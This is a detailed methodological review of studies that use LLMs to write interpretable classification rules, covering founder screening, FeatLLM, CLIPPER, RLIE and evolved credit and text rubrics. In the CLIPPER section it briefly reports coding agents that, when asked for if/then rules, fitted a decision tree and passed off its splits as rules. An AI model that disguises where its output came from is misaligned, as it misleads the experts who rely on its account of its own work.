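Mahesh and colleagues use the 4,500 public profiles. Their prompt gives GPT-5.2 the layout of a founder record, eight example rules and 120 founders, half of them successful. The even split discourages rules that merely predict failure, which would be right 91% of the time. GPT-5.2 returns 30 rules, each with a name, a one-line description and a Python expression that evaluates to true or false. The researchers settled on 120 founders and 30 rules by trial. With 50 founders in the prompt, only 30% of the rules met the coverage limits, and most covered under 1% of founders. With 50 rules per request, only 40% passed the filters,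 compared with 63% with 30 rules per request.

Python then runs every rule on all 4,500 founders, and a rule must pass three filters to be kept. Its lift, which is the success rate among the founders it covers divided by the overall success rate, must exceed 1. Its p-value must be below 0.05, so a useless rule would pass this filter about one time in twenty. Its coverage must be between 1% (45 founders) and 50%.

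Before the second round, the system sorts founders into four or five clusters by which rules they satisfy. If a large cluster has a success rate near the average, the current rules don't separate its successful founders from the rest. After the first round, 68% of founders were in such clusters, and the top rules missed 57% of the successful founders. The next prompt contains a description of these gaps, example founders from them and a question about what distinguishes the successful ones. The 30 new rules are narrower. Median coverage among the significant ones fell from 11.0% to 3.0%, and median lift rose from 1.46 to 1.88.

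Logistic regression combines the rules. It trains on four fifths of the founders, predicts the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every founder has a prediction. The researchers set the cut-off for flagging a founder to maximise F0.5, a score that combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged founders who succeeded) with recall $R$ (the share of successful founders flagged) and favours precision:

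$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

### Reading one rule

The paper prints one rule, `elite_school_and_exit`, as code. Slightly shortened and rearranged, it amounts to this:

```
ranks = [parse_qs(degree["qs_ranking"]) for degree in founder["educations"]]
exits = founder["ipos"] + founder["acquisitions"]
any(rank <= 50 for rank in ranks) and len(exits) > 0
```

The first half of the code goes through the founder's degrees and looks for a university ranked 50th or better. The second half adds up her past stock-market listings and acquisitions and checks that the total is above zero. An investor who can follow the code can question details that the rule's name doesn't reveal. Any degree counts, so a one-year master's is worth as much as a doctorate. Every exit counts, whatever the price. The paper gives no reason for setting the cutoff at 50.

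Mahesh and colleagues name the function `parse_qs` but don't print its code, so readers can't check how it handles a missing ranking. The function turns a university's ranking into a number, and the rule works only if a missing ranking becomes a large number. If the function returned 0, every founder from an unranked university would count as elite.

Many investors don't read Python and would rely on the description instead. GPT-5.2 also writes the description, and no step in the pipeline compares it with the code. The two can differ, as in a rule from CLIPPER, another system that has LLMs write code. The rule predicts an income above $50,000. Its comment mentions high education, marriage and consistent work hours, but the code also requires an age of at least 30.

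### The reported results

| Model | Precision | Recall | Reported F0.5 | F0.5 from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, predicting directly | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Rules, round 1 | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% | 28.0% |
| Rules, round 2 | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 29.8% |

Mahesh and colleagues write that their approach outperforms GPT-4o, citing the round 2 figures. Round 2 has higher precision than GPT-4o but a slightly lower reported F0.5.

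The reported figures can't all be directly comparable. Round 2 has the same recall as GPT-4o and higher precision, so its F0.5 should be higher too. The formula gives 29.8% for round 2, almost five points away from the reported score, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Averaging could explain some of it, because the mean of five F0.5 scores needn't equal the F0.5 of the mean precision and recall. But Chen and colleagues also average over folds, and the largest such gap in their table of nine LLMs is 0.7 points.

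Round 2 flags about 176 founders and GPT-4o flags about 220, and 66 founders in each group succeeded. If the two shortlists were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference in precision would run from about −2 to +17 points, so even round 2's advantage in precision is uncertain. The rise in precision from round 1 to round 2 doesn't prove that the new rules helped, because a stricter cut-off also tends to raise precision and lower recall, and the paper doesn't compare the two rounds at equal recall.

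Precision would also be lower in practice. At the market's success rate of 1.9%, a model with round 2's hit and false-alarm rates would have a precision of about 10%, not 37.5%.

The same comparison lists the accelerator Y Combinator at 14.0% precision and leading venture firms at 23.0%. Chen and colleagues report these firms' records in the market as 3.2% and 5.6%, respectively. Neither pair measures how well an investor can judge an anonymised profile or a rule.

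### Weak points in the evaluation

The filters use the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those whose outcomes the regression later predicts. A useless rule that covers 45 founders should include about four successes, but about 5% of the time it includes eight or more and passes the filter. Those chance successes are spread over all five parts of the data, so when the regression learns a positive weight from four parts, the rule also appears to predict success in the fifth. Mahesh and colleagues accept a 5% false-positive rate because the rules "receive additional validation" in cross-validation, but that validation isn't independent of the filter. The second prompt also draws on the outcomes of all founders, which adds to the problem.

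The scores are probably somewhat too high, but only modestly. If all 60 candidate rules were useless, about three would pass the significance test, but 40 passed, so most of the rules carry some signal. Running the filters separately inside each training part would have removed the doubt about the scores.

The five round 2 rules that the paper highlights have a different problem. Four of them fall below the stated coverage minimum:

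| Rule | Coverage | Founders covered | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cybersecurity_domain_depth` | 0.38% | 17 | 10 |
| `ipo_only_exit` | 0.47% | 21 | 9 |
| `repeat_exit_founder` | 0.62% | 28 | 11 |
| `board_plus_exit` | 0.89% | 40 | 13 |
| `founder_scaled_500plus` | 1.51% | 68 | 21 |

The counts follow from the published lifts and coverages. All four rules are statistically significant, so they must be among the 21 that the paper counts as significant in round 2. If the system enforced the minimum, at most 17 of the 30 rules passed, or 57% instead of 70%.

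The cybersecurity rule has the highest lift in the study, 6.54, but it matched only 17 founders, ten of whom succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 36% to 78%, even before accounting for the rule being the best of 30 attempts. GPT-5.2 also wrote the rule after seeing examples of successful founders whom the earlier rules had missed, so it may partly describe those people. An investor might well find the rule convincing anyway, since technical depth in security sounds like a real advantage.

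On the claim about experts, the paper reports no fitted weights and no expert's opinion of a rule, an answer or a prediction. It suggests explaining a prediction by listing the rules that hold for the founder. An investor could use this list to judge whether the rules are relevant and to compare the answers with the founder's record, but she couldn't check the weights because the paper doesn't report them. The paper also doesn't say how many rules the final regression used. If it kept every significant rule from both rounds, it had 40, which is too many to work through by hand.

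### One rule against twenty-eight features

Ihlamur (2026), who also co-authored the founder-screening study, wrote 28 features by hand for the same 4,500 profiles in *When Career Data Runs Out*. They include the size of the largest company a founder had worked for and whether the founder's degree fits the startup's field. The classifier uses 227 boosted trees with one split each. Since no tree combines two features, the log-odds add up feature by feature, much as in a rule model. Before the trees are applied, a fixed rule predicts success for any founder with a prior exit.

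This model reached an F0.5 of 0.303 on 900 held-out founders and 0.281 on the private half of the benchmark. The prior-exit rule alone scored 0.289 on the same 900 founders, so using 28 features and 227 trees added only 0.014.

That comparison depends heavily on which founders were in the held-back 900. The same prior-exit rule has an F0.5 of about 0.17 on the 3,600 training founders, 0.29 on the 900 and 0.20 on everyone, so a lucky split raised its score by more than most of these models differ from each other. Among the training founders, 106 had an exit, and 26 of those (24.5%) succeeded. Among the 900, the rule found 13 successes, and its score implies that it flagged 36 people. The combined totals of 142 founders and 39 successes exactly match those implied by the figures Mahesh and colleagues give for their own prior-exit rule, so two separate programs identify the same founders as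 having had an exit.

The 0.20 score is also a useful baseline for Mahesh and colleagues, who make predictions for all 4,500 founders. Their first round scores 0.277, so the other rules seem to improve on using prior exits alone, though the reservation about the filters still applies.

Ihlamur also had Claude Haiku, a small LLM, extract nine features from the prose version of each profile, such as depth of expertise and signs of conviction. When it had processed two thirds of the profiles, the cross-validated F0.5 was 0.261, up from 0.254. With all of them, it was 0.253. Both changes are well within the standard deviations of about 0.03. The features didn't help because the benchmark's software generates the prose from the same structured fields, so it gave the LLM no new information. A founder's own biography or pitch might contain more. The trained model nevertheless gave the nine features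 26.4% of its total importance. From that figure, an expert would reasonably conclude that a quarter of the model depended on traits such as conviction, even though dropping those features made no difference to accuracy.

Some of Ihlamur's interpretations don't follow from the data either. Ihlamur calls educational prestige noise by itself, because founders whom the model wrongly flagged as likely to succeed had more prestigious degrees than those it rightly flagged. But the model had flagged both groups, and a founder with a modest degree needs other strengths to be flagged. Figures from Mahesh and colleagues imply that, across all 4,500 founders, 19.6% of those from a top-10 university succeeded, compared with 7.6% of the rest. Ihlamur also describes a validation score of about 0.30 as the limit of what career data can predict, but cites two other entries on the benchmark's leaderboard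 that use the same profiles and score 0.340 and 0.366.

### FeatLLM, an earlier system with the same idea

Mahesh and colleagues say their work differs from earlier work mainly in using an LLM to generate code. They criticise a system they call FeatLLM as slow, expensive and inconsistent because it queries the LLM for every case. The paper they cite for it is by Balek and colleagues, whose system does work that way. Han, Yoon and colleagues introduced the actual FeatLLM in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (2024), and it already turned rules into code.

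FeatLLM is for tables with very few labelled cases, often between 4 and 64. It first prompts GPT-3.5 to reason from general knowledge about how each column relates to the outcome, then to write, for each possible outcome, ten conditions that also fit the examples. A second prompt has the LLM translate the conditions into a Python function, which records whether each case meets each condition as a one or a zero. A linear model then learns a weight for each condition. The weights can't be negative, so a condition that the LLM proposed as a sign of heart disease can either count towards heart disease or have no effect. The system repeats the process 20 times and averages the resulting probabilities.

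With four labelled cases, FeatLLM's average AUC over eleven datasets was 77.9 (50 is chance), compared with 65.5 for logistic regression on the original columns. With 16 cases, the scores were closer, at 80.7 and 76.3. Prior knowledge evidently helps most when there is little training data.

Averaging 20 runs improves accuracy but makes the classifier harder to read, because ten conditions for each of two outcomes in every run add up to 400 rules. The averaged probability also no longer decomposes exactly, because the average of 20 sigmoid curves isn't the sigmoid of one sum. A single run with 20 rules would decompose exactly, but Han and colleagues found that AUC fell by about 6.5 points without averaging.

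The researchers also found that, on average, 79% of the LLM's conditions separated the outcomes better than chance in the intended direction, with a low of 60% on one health survey. The rest were useless or backwards, although the prompt had asked for conditions that made sense and matched the examples. Removing conditions with weights near zero raised the average to 91%. When the researchers added irrelevant columns from a census to a heart-disease dataset, only 1–2% of the rules used them, but columns from a closely related dataset could still mislead the LLM.

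### CLIPPER, which asks for one rule at a time

CLIPPER keeps its models much smaller. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, by Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, starts from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999, and changes only the step that finds the next rule. SLIPPER searches through possible conditions, while CLIPPER asks a coding LLM, usually the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both use boosting, which directs each new rule at the cases that the earlier rules got wrong:

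1. Every training case has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. CLIPPER draws up to 100 cases, favouring heavy ones, and asks the LLM for one rule that picks out a group of positive cases.
2. It runs the rule on all training cases and adds up the weights of the positive cases the rule covers, $p$, and of the negative cases it covers, $q$.
3. If the rule separates the two well enough, it joins the model with the score $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Otherwise CLIPPER discards it and adjusts a default score that applies to every case.
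4. Covered positives become lighter and covered negatives heavier, and the next round begins.

CLIPPER classifies a case by adding the default to the scores of the rules that hold and checking whether the total is positive. The prediction is again a weighted sum, computed without an LLM.

The scores are harder to interpret than the weights of a logistic regression, because each depends on the rules added before it. In an example run on census data with 250 people, the LLM considered the condition "married, with at least a bachelor's degree, and working at least 40 hours a week" in two rounds. In the first round, $p$ was 0.141 and $q$ was 0.021, which would give a score of +0.91. After two rules were added to the model and the same people were reweighted, $p$ was 0.045 and $q$ was 0.057, which would give −0.11. CLIPPER would reject the second version, but every score it accepts after the first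 comes from reweighted cases, so an expert can't compare those scores with the success rates she knows.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen tested CLIPPER on seven tabular datasets, including income, stroke and re-arrest. When CLIPPER and SLIPPER both saw 100 cases per round, CLIPPER had the lower error at all nine training sizes, such as 22.5% against 23.4% with 1,200 training cases. But SLIPPER can also search all the data at once, and when it did, it had a lower error than the basic CLIPPER beyond about 500 cases. A version of CLIPPER that also receives the best single condition for each column, found by SLIPPER's search, was ahead at eight of the nine sizes. The differences on tabular data were small. On five text datasets, where an LLM can use the meanings of words, CLIPPER's error with 750 training cases was 14.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%.

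To test whether background knowledge explains CLIPPER's results on tabular data, the researchers replaced the names of columns, categories and outcomes with meaningless codes. Average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. It rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on four of them and fell on two, stroke and college attendance. So the names help, but CLIPPER is nearly as accurate without them, even though neither the LLM nor a reader could then tell what a rule is about. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rules reflect an understanding of the field. The test also can't show whether the names help because the LLM has general knowledge of the field or because it remembers these datasets, which have been public for years.

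Experts also can't tell from readable rules where they came from. The researchers gave the same task to general-purpose coding agents and told them to submit a short list of if/then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent based on OpenAI's Sol model installed a standard machine-learning library. In one of those runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits into if/then form. Once the instructions ruled this out, the agent's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. An expert reading the original rules might therefore have mistaken the output of an ordinary tree learner for an LLM's knowledge of lending or medicine.

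### How many rules a person can inspect

The median number of rules in a CLIPPER model ranges from 4.5 to 13.5 across versions and training sizes, which Kumar, Cohen and Cohen call "well within the range humans can inspect". But with 2,000 training cases, the version with the most assistance produced anywhere from 1 to 74 rules. A rule can also contain several conditions, and the income rule with the misleading comment has four. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen caution in the appendix that their counts describe the size of the model "rather than human effort".

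They cite Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) for the claim about inspection. *Assessing model requirements for explainable AI* proposes seven questions for finding out what kind of explanation an application needs, and tries them in interviews about a manufacturing scenario. Interviews can establish what those users want from a model, but not how many rules a person can check before missing errors, and an answer from one factory wouldn't carry over to loans or patients. Heider (2025) later described explainability as specific to the application and the user, which argues against any general limit. The 13.5 rules may still be manageable, but the citation doesn't establish that.

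### What code settles

The practical case for writing rules as code is strong. Having an LLM apply 30 rules to 4,500 founders takes 135,000 separate questions, or 4,500 calls if all the rules go in one prompt. Mahesh and colleagues need only one call per round, and a coded rule gives the same answers each time it is run. Code also compares only the fields it receives, whereas an evaluator LLM might recognise a founder and answer using information from its training data about her later career. Before anonymisation, an LLM without web access identified 17.2% of a sample of successful founders from their records. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 1.3% by removing names and dates.

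An error in code, however, affects every case the code applies to in the same way. An evaluator LLM may be wrong about one founder and right about the next, so asking it twice can expose the error. Rerunning a faulty `parse_qs` only repeats the error, so someone has to read the function or compare its output with real records.

Rules with the same name may also have different definitions. The two founder studies agree on who has had an exit but seem to disagree on who has had two. Ihlamur gives success rates of 22.8% for one exit and 60.0% for two, which fit 23 of 101 founders and 3 of 5 in the training data. The figures of Mahesh and colleagues imply 28 founders with two or more exits in the full set, far more than expected if a random split put only 5 in the training data. Perhaps one program counts exits and the other counts kinds of exit, so that two acquisitions count as two in the first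 and one in the second. Ihlamur has released the code, so readers can check that program's definition, but Mahesh and colleagues print only a description of this rule.

Finally, the record may be incomplete. Chen and colleagues warn that an empty acquisitions field may mean either that a founder never sold a company or that the information is missing. They filled such gaps from a second source where they found a clear match and left the rest empty. If neither source recorded a founder's sale, the prior-exit rule returns 0, and an investor who traces that 0 back through the code will find only an empty list.

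## Benchmark tests of rules answered by a language model

Coded rules need structured fields, but much of what doctors, lenders and reviewers know about a case is in prose. A program can easily search prose only for particular words. It can find "mouse" in the summary of a scientific article, but it cannot tell whether the article reports an experiment, because authors describe experiments in many ways. An evaluator LLM can answer that question directly, though the meaning of its answer depends on how the system asks.

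### Word counts, embeddings and questions

The simplest way to prepare text for a readable classifier is to count words. A *bag-of-words* model has one column per word and learns a weight for each, usually after a correction called TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. Anyone can look up a word's weight, but Balek and colleagues call this "spurious interpretability" because each feature stands for one specific word, which makes rules built on these features too narrow and hard to interpret. In earlier work on coronavirus research, some of the same researchers could infer that an article reported an experiment only from words such as "mouse".

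SciBERT, a neural network trained on scientific text, turns an abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. These numbers predict well, but none of them corresponds to a named feature.

Balek and colleagues chose seven criteria for judging an abstract, including rigor, novelty, grammar and discipline, and expanded them into 62 features. They then asked Llama 2, an open LLM from 2023, one question per feature for each of 5,000 abstracts, which took 310,000 prompts. They used the answers to predict whether coronavirus articles had more citations than the median for their age, and which of five grades an expert jury had given to Czech research articles.

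| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, citations | Accuracy, expert grade |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive guess) | 50.2% | 18.0% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 62.5% | 34.3% |
| 62 LLM-answered features | 59.7% | 35.5% |
| Word counts and LLM-answered features | 65.3% | 39.3% |
| SciBERT embeddings | 62.5% | 40.8% |

Balek and colleagues describe the 62 features as performing similarly to SciBERT. The features scored 2.8 points lower on citations and 5.3 points lower on grades. The test sets had only about 600 and 400 articles, so both gaps could be due to chance, but the true gap on grades could also be ten points.

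Balek and colleagues trained boosted trees on the readable features, but the resulting classifier isn't readable itself. They chose boosted trees because these consistently did better than the alternatives, including logistic regression, and used SHAP to explain the predictions afterwards. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how accurate a short weighted sum of the same features would be.

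The features also may not measure what their names suggest. The LLM's answers about grammar errors correlated only weakly (0.14) with those of LanguageTool, a standard grammar checker. Yet the LLM's answers were related to the experts' grades (0.22), and LanguageTool's weren't. Balek and colleagues conclude that the LLM's version captures something relevant to quality, which may be right, but what it captures may not be grammar. A reader who understands the name "grammar errors" therefore still can't be sure what made the LLM answer yes. A feature like "mouse" has the opposite problem, because she knows exactly when it is present but has to guess what it signifies.

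### Advice drawn from the features

Balek and colleagues also looked for *action rules*, which recommend changing a feature to reach a better outcome. According to one rule, raising rigor from medium to high would move about 17% of all the Czech articles from a bad grade to a good one. But the feature is Llama 2's rating of the abstract's rigor, which an author can change by rewriting the abstract. Balek and colleagues suggest rewriting their own abstract in this way to make it seem more novel and replicable.

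On the coronavirus articles, all six main action rules include changing replicability from yes to no as a way to be cited more. An expert would see immediately that this is bad advice and that the pattern must have some other cause. Balek and colleagues don't comment on it, but readers can notice a fault like this in a readable rule and would never find it among 768 unnamed numbers.

In a survey, 41 students, academics and business professionals rated how relevant LLM-proposed features were to a prediction task. Each person rated 20 features for one of five datasets. Of the 100 features, 27 averaged at least 4 out of 5, and four averaged below 2. Respondents did not judge whether the LLM's answers were true or the weights were right.

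### Rules that ask for the verdict

The survey covered features proposed by GPT-4o and answered by a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. Balek and colleagues applied this automatic workflow to the two sets of articles and three other datasets: customer queries to a bank, sentences from a white supremacist forum, and food recall notices.

On the bank queries, which have 77 possible intents, the LLM-answered features reached 59% accuracy, compared with 77% for word counts. On hate speech, the features reached 65% accuracy and word counts reached 87%, but always answering "no hate speech" also gives 87%. The features found 54% of the hateful sentences, compared with 14% for word counts.

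The features did slightly better on the food recalls, at 93% against 91%. The task was to predict the category of hazard, and one of the features was `hazard_type`, which Balek and colleagues acknowledge is the LLM's own prediction of that category. Their prompt allowed GPT-4o to extract values matching the target if the text implied them. The bank data have a similar feature, `intent_category`, with values such as `activate_my_card`.

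A feature like this makes the decomposition nearly useless. An inspector would learn that the classifier predicted a biological hazard mainly because an LLM answered "biological" when asked for the type of hazard. She could still check that answer against the recall notice, but this would mean redoing the whole classification rather than checking one factor in it.

The system in *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a subtler version of the problem. It first shows an LLM 20 labelled examples and asks for five rules. One rule for predicting which of two tweets got more retweets was that tweets with stronger emotional language do better. An LLM judge then applies each rule to each training case and answers +1 if the rule favours the positive outcome, −1 if it favours the negative one and 0 if it doesn't apply. A rule with a weight of 0.2 therefore adds 0.2 to the log-odds, subtracts 0.2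 or has no effect.

RLIE drops rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the training cases and fits an elastic net to the rest. It picks the 20 training cases where the predicted probability is furthest from the true outcome, shows them to the LLM along with the current rules, and asks for five new or revised rules. It keeps at most ten rules and stops after three rounds without improvement. In one example on retweets, the second round added a rule that clear, immediately understandable tweets do better in news contexts, and the weight of an earlier rule about urgency stayed at zero. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.0% in three rounds.

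In the retweet task, the judge's prompt contains one rule and both tweets, and the judge answers which tweet will get more retweets according to the rule. An expert can check, for example, whether one tweet is more emotional than the other. But the judge may also have relied on other signs of popularity in the tweets, and an expert couldn't tell this from its answer of +1 or −1.

Yang and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Zhong and colleagues, which asks an LLM whether statements hold for a text and uses the answers as inputs to a logistic regression. On retweets, this method reached 50.0% and RLIE reached 65.7%. The two methods differ in several other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that RLIE's judge is using its own predictions. Comparing the same rules under a factual prompt and a predictive one would help to show whether it is.

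### Who should add up the rules

Once RLIE has its rules and weights, it can compute the weighted sum. Alternatively, it can give the rules to an LLM and ask for an overall prediction, with or without the weights. Yang and colleagues tried these options on six tasks, which included detecting fake hotel reviews, signs of stress in online posts and AI-written text. Averaged over the tasks, the accuracies were as follows:

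| How the system predicts | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.5% | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| LLM with the rules | 70.8% | 69.2% | 67.1% |
| LLM with rules and weights | 68.6% | 68.8% | 65.5% |
| LLM with rules, weights and the sum's prediction | 71.7% | 69.1% | 68.5% |

The weighted sum was the most accurate with all three LLMs. Adding the weights to the prompt lowered accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of LLM and task and raised it in five. Even when the prompt included the sum's prediction, the LLM sometimes gave a different answer and was less accurate as a result. In predicting which papers would be highly cited, DeepSeek's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 64.6% for the sum.

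Yang and colleagues conclude that LLMs are good at proposing and interpreting rules but unreliable at combining them with numerical weights. This may be true, but the experiment changes two things at once. For the weighted sum, the judge considers each rule in a separate prompt. In the other conditions, the LLM has to apply all the rules and reach a verdict in a single prompt, so some of its errors may come from applying the rules rather than adding up the weights. Giving the LLM the judge's answers together with the weights would have separated these two sources of error. The retweet prompt for the third condition also includes an instruction to use the regression model's suggested label as a reference, but the label itself is missing.

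Whatever the cause of the gap, the weighted sum has another advantage for expert validation, which is that the rules' contributions add up to the prediction. This is no longer true if an LLM makes the final prediction, because the rules and weights then inform the prediction without determining it.

The reported weights are surprisingly small, however. For predicting which of two headlines gets more clicks, RLIE kept three rules, with weights of 0.039 (surprise), 0.005 (relatability) and zero (urgency). Together they can move the log-odds by at most 0.044. If the baseline, which the paper doesn't report, is close to zero, every prediction lies between 49% and 51%. The relatability weight is also too small to reverse the surprise rule's prediction, so the relatability rule can change which headline is chosen only when the surprise rule doesn't apply.

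Small weights can also push the probabilities too close to 50%. Yang and colleagues measured the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was smaller for the sum than for the LLM with the rules on five of the six tasks, for instance 0.12 against 0.48 on retweets. On AI-written text, though, the sum's gap was 0.25 while its accuracy was 91%. Only 9% of the predictions were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that gap. Most of it must come from correct predictions made with too little confidence. An expert who reads these probabilities literally would trust the model too little.

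### Readable rules against direct classification

The obvious alternative to a set of readable rules is an LLM that reads the case and answers directly. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, by Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi of Amazon Web Services, compares the two on news topics (AG News), emotions in online comments (GoEmotions) and credit risk (HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans).

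The system uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM, to write a list of ten yes/no features, called a rubric, and to answer it. Logistic regression learns the feature weights. In each of 15 rounds, the LLM receives the current rubric and feedback on which classes the classifier confuses, how often each feature holds in each class, and how much accuracy changes when each feature is removed. The LLM then keeps the most useful features and replaces others. The system keeps the new rubric only if it scores better in cross-validation on the training cases.

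| Dataset | Word counts | First rubric | Evolved rubric | Direct LLM classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| GoEmotions (7 emotions) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| HELOC (at risk or not) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Average | 57.9% | 60.9% | 63.8% | 59.7% |

Each dataset had only 500 cases, split into 400 for training and 100 for testing, and the figures are averages over three such splits. The evolved rubric's lead on GoEmotions is about two comments in a hundred, which is well within chance. Its deficit on AG News and its lead on HELOC are much larger. The rubric has the higher overall average only because of HELOC. On the two text datasets alone, direct classification averages 64.2% and the rubric 61.2%.

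The benefit of evolving the rubric is also uncertain. On GoEmotions, the first improved rubric raised the cross-validation score by 10 to 12 points, but the final gain on test cases was 6.3 points. Such a gap is common when a search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, because part of its score is luck.

The comparison with the direct LLM is uneven because the rubric's weights were learned from 400 labelled cases, while the direct LLM was given none. On HELOC, even a word-count model, also trained on 400 cases, beat the direct LLM by more than 11 points. So the result doesn't show that readable rules are better than an opaque model with the same information. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi didn't include a classifier trained on HELOC's original numbers, which would have been a much stronger baseline.

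The same reservation applies to RLIE, which had up to 200 training and 200 validation cases. It beat direct classification by DeepSeek on all six tasks, with an average accuracy of 73.5% against 64.7%. Giving DeepSeek a few labelled examples raised its average only to 64.9%. *FELIX* (Malberg, 2024) reports a fairer test, because it includes a fine-tuned text classifier, which also learns from labels. On five text tasks, readable LLM-made features did better than both this classifier and direct LLM classification. The LLMs in that study are now old, and stronger ones might change the result in either direction, since they can both classify and answer rules more accurately.

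Some of the evolved features also have the same problem as word counts. The emotion rubric checks whether a comment contains words such as "nervous", "worried" or "scared", because the LLM was prompted to propose concrete features and avoid subjective judgment. A program could search for the listed words. An LLM may also accept similar words, which is useful, but then the reader doesn't know exactly which words count.

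### A failure that needs no readable rules to find

The direct LLM did badly on HELOC because it labelled 77–85% of applicants "at risk", although only half were. It correctly labelled at least 80% of the risky applicants but at most 26% of the safe ones. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi write that overall accuracy conceals this bias but "the interpretable feature layer exposes" it.

On a balanced test with two classes, an accuracy of 50.7% is an obvious failure, but it doesn't reveal the cause. An analyst can find the cause by counting how many applicants in each class the model got right. This requires only the predictions and the true outcomes, so it works for any classifier. The researchers found the direct LLM's bias even though it has no feature layer to inspect. Readable features could help explain why a model favours one class.

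### What a credit officer could check

The HELOC rubric is a useful test of the claim that experts can validate the predictions, because Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi print all ten rules with their weights. In credit reports, a "trade" is a credit account, and the revolving burden is the share of available credit that the applicant has used, such as on credit cards. The last column converts each weight into an odds ratio.

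| Rule, shortened | Absolute weight | Multiplies or divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving burden above 40% | 0.652 | 1.9 |
| Fewer than 15 satisfactory trades | 0.539 | 1.7 |
| Last illegal trade within 12 months | 0.505 | 1.7 |
| Under 90% legal trades | 0.399 | 1.5 |
| First trade under 100 months ago, and at least 3 new trades in a year | 0.374 | 1.5 |
| At least 2 banks with a high ratio | 0.314 | 1.4 |
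| Trades insolvent for over 60 days | 0.285 | 1.3 |
| At least 3 inquiries in six months, and at most 25 trades | 0.131 | 1.1 |
| At most 5 trades, at least 2 of them new | 0.088 | 1.1 |
| Instalment burden above 85% | 0.050 | 1.1 |

Most of the answers are easy to check. For example, a credit officer can look at the credit report and dispute an answer that an applicant's revolving burden is above 40%. But HELOC is a table of numbers that the researchers turned into text, and every rule is a numerical comparison that code could make exactly, so using an evaluator LLM only adds a chance of error. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi acknowledge that such errors pass directly into the classifier and should be measured separately, but they report no measurement.

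Missing values could cause errors even if code answered the rules. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the lowest value in every listed column is −9, including percentages and counts. Since neither can be negative, −9 must be a placeholder, presumably for missing information. Read as a number, it satisfies both "fewer than 15 satisfactory trades" and "under 90% legal trades", so both would appear to be true of an applicant with an empty record. The paper doesn't specify which copy of the data the researchers used or whether they removed such cases.

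Some of the wording is harder to check. The paper doesn't define an "illegal trade" or a bank "with high ratio", and an officer can't confirm a rule without knowing what it counts. "Illegal trade" probably comes from the column names, because the Hugging Face copy has a column called `months_since_last_illegal_trade`. Column names vary, though, and the description by Pentyala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *HELOC Dataset*, uses names such as `MSinceOldestTradeOpen`. The developer would need to supply definitions along with the rubric.

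The weights are the weakest part of the rubric. They are absolute values, so they don't show whether a rule raises or lowers the predicted risk. Anyone who meets the ninth rule (at most five trades) also meets the second (fewer than 15 satisfactory trades), so the ninth rule's weight may well be negative, like that of the second exit rule in the founder example. Yet comments such as "high revolving debt" suggest that every rule counts against the applicant. The rubric also omits the baseline, so an officer couldn't recompute any of the probabilities. A developer could fix both problems by printing the signs and the baseline.

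Even with signs, an expert would need data to check the thresholds. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi write that an expert can "immediately validate" such splits "against regulatory guidelines", but they name no guideline that sets a limit of 40% or 15 accounts. The rule also treats an applicant who has used 41% of her credit the same as one who has used 95%. An officer might reasonably object, but couldn't tell from the rubric whether a different threshold would predict better.

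She could also look for missing factors by comparing the rules with the available columns. None of the ten rules uses `estimate_of_risk`, which is a column in the Hugging Face copy. The search may have rejected this column, or the researchers may have left it out of the text. The paper is also inconsistent about where the rules came from. Two of the ten survived from the first rubric according to the main text, but seven did according to the appendix. If seven is right, the LLM proposed most of the thresholds before it received any feedback from the classifier.

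No credit officer took part in the study. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi say the rubric's explanations could support the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. They say that establishing legal validity would first require audits for fairness and proxy discrimination and a review by domain experts, but they did not carry these out.

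## Resampling tests of whether the same rules return

A credit officer who approved all ten HELOC rules would have approved the result of one search on one sample of 400 applicants. If 400 other applicants had led to ten different rules, her approval would be weak evidence that the rules hold for lending in general, because they would partly reflect which applicants were sampled. She would also have to review a new set of rules every time the developer refitted the model.

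Developers can test for this by refitting a model on slightly different sets of cases and counting how many rules come back. *MOSS* (2025), which describes a method for learning stable rule sets, compares two sets $A$ and $B$ with the Dice-Sørensen coefficient:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If two models have eight rules each and share four of them, their score is 0.5. The method's score is the average over all pairs of refits.

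Two sets of rules can overlap by chance, so the coefficient needs a baseline. For two sets of eight rules picked at random, the average coefficient is 0.16 with 50 candidates and 0.36 with 22. The coefficient also counts a paraphrase as a different rule, which matters more for rules written in sentences than for rules that compare a column with a number.

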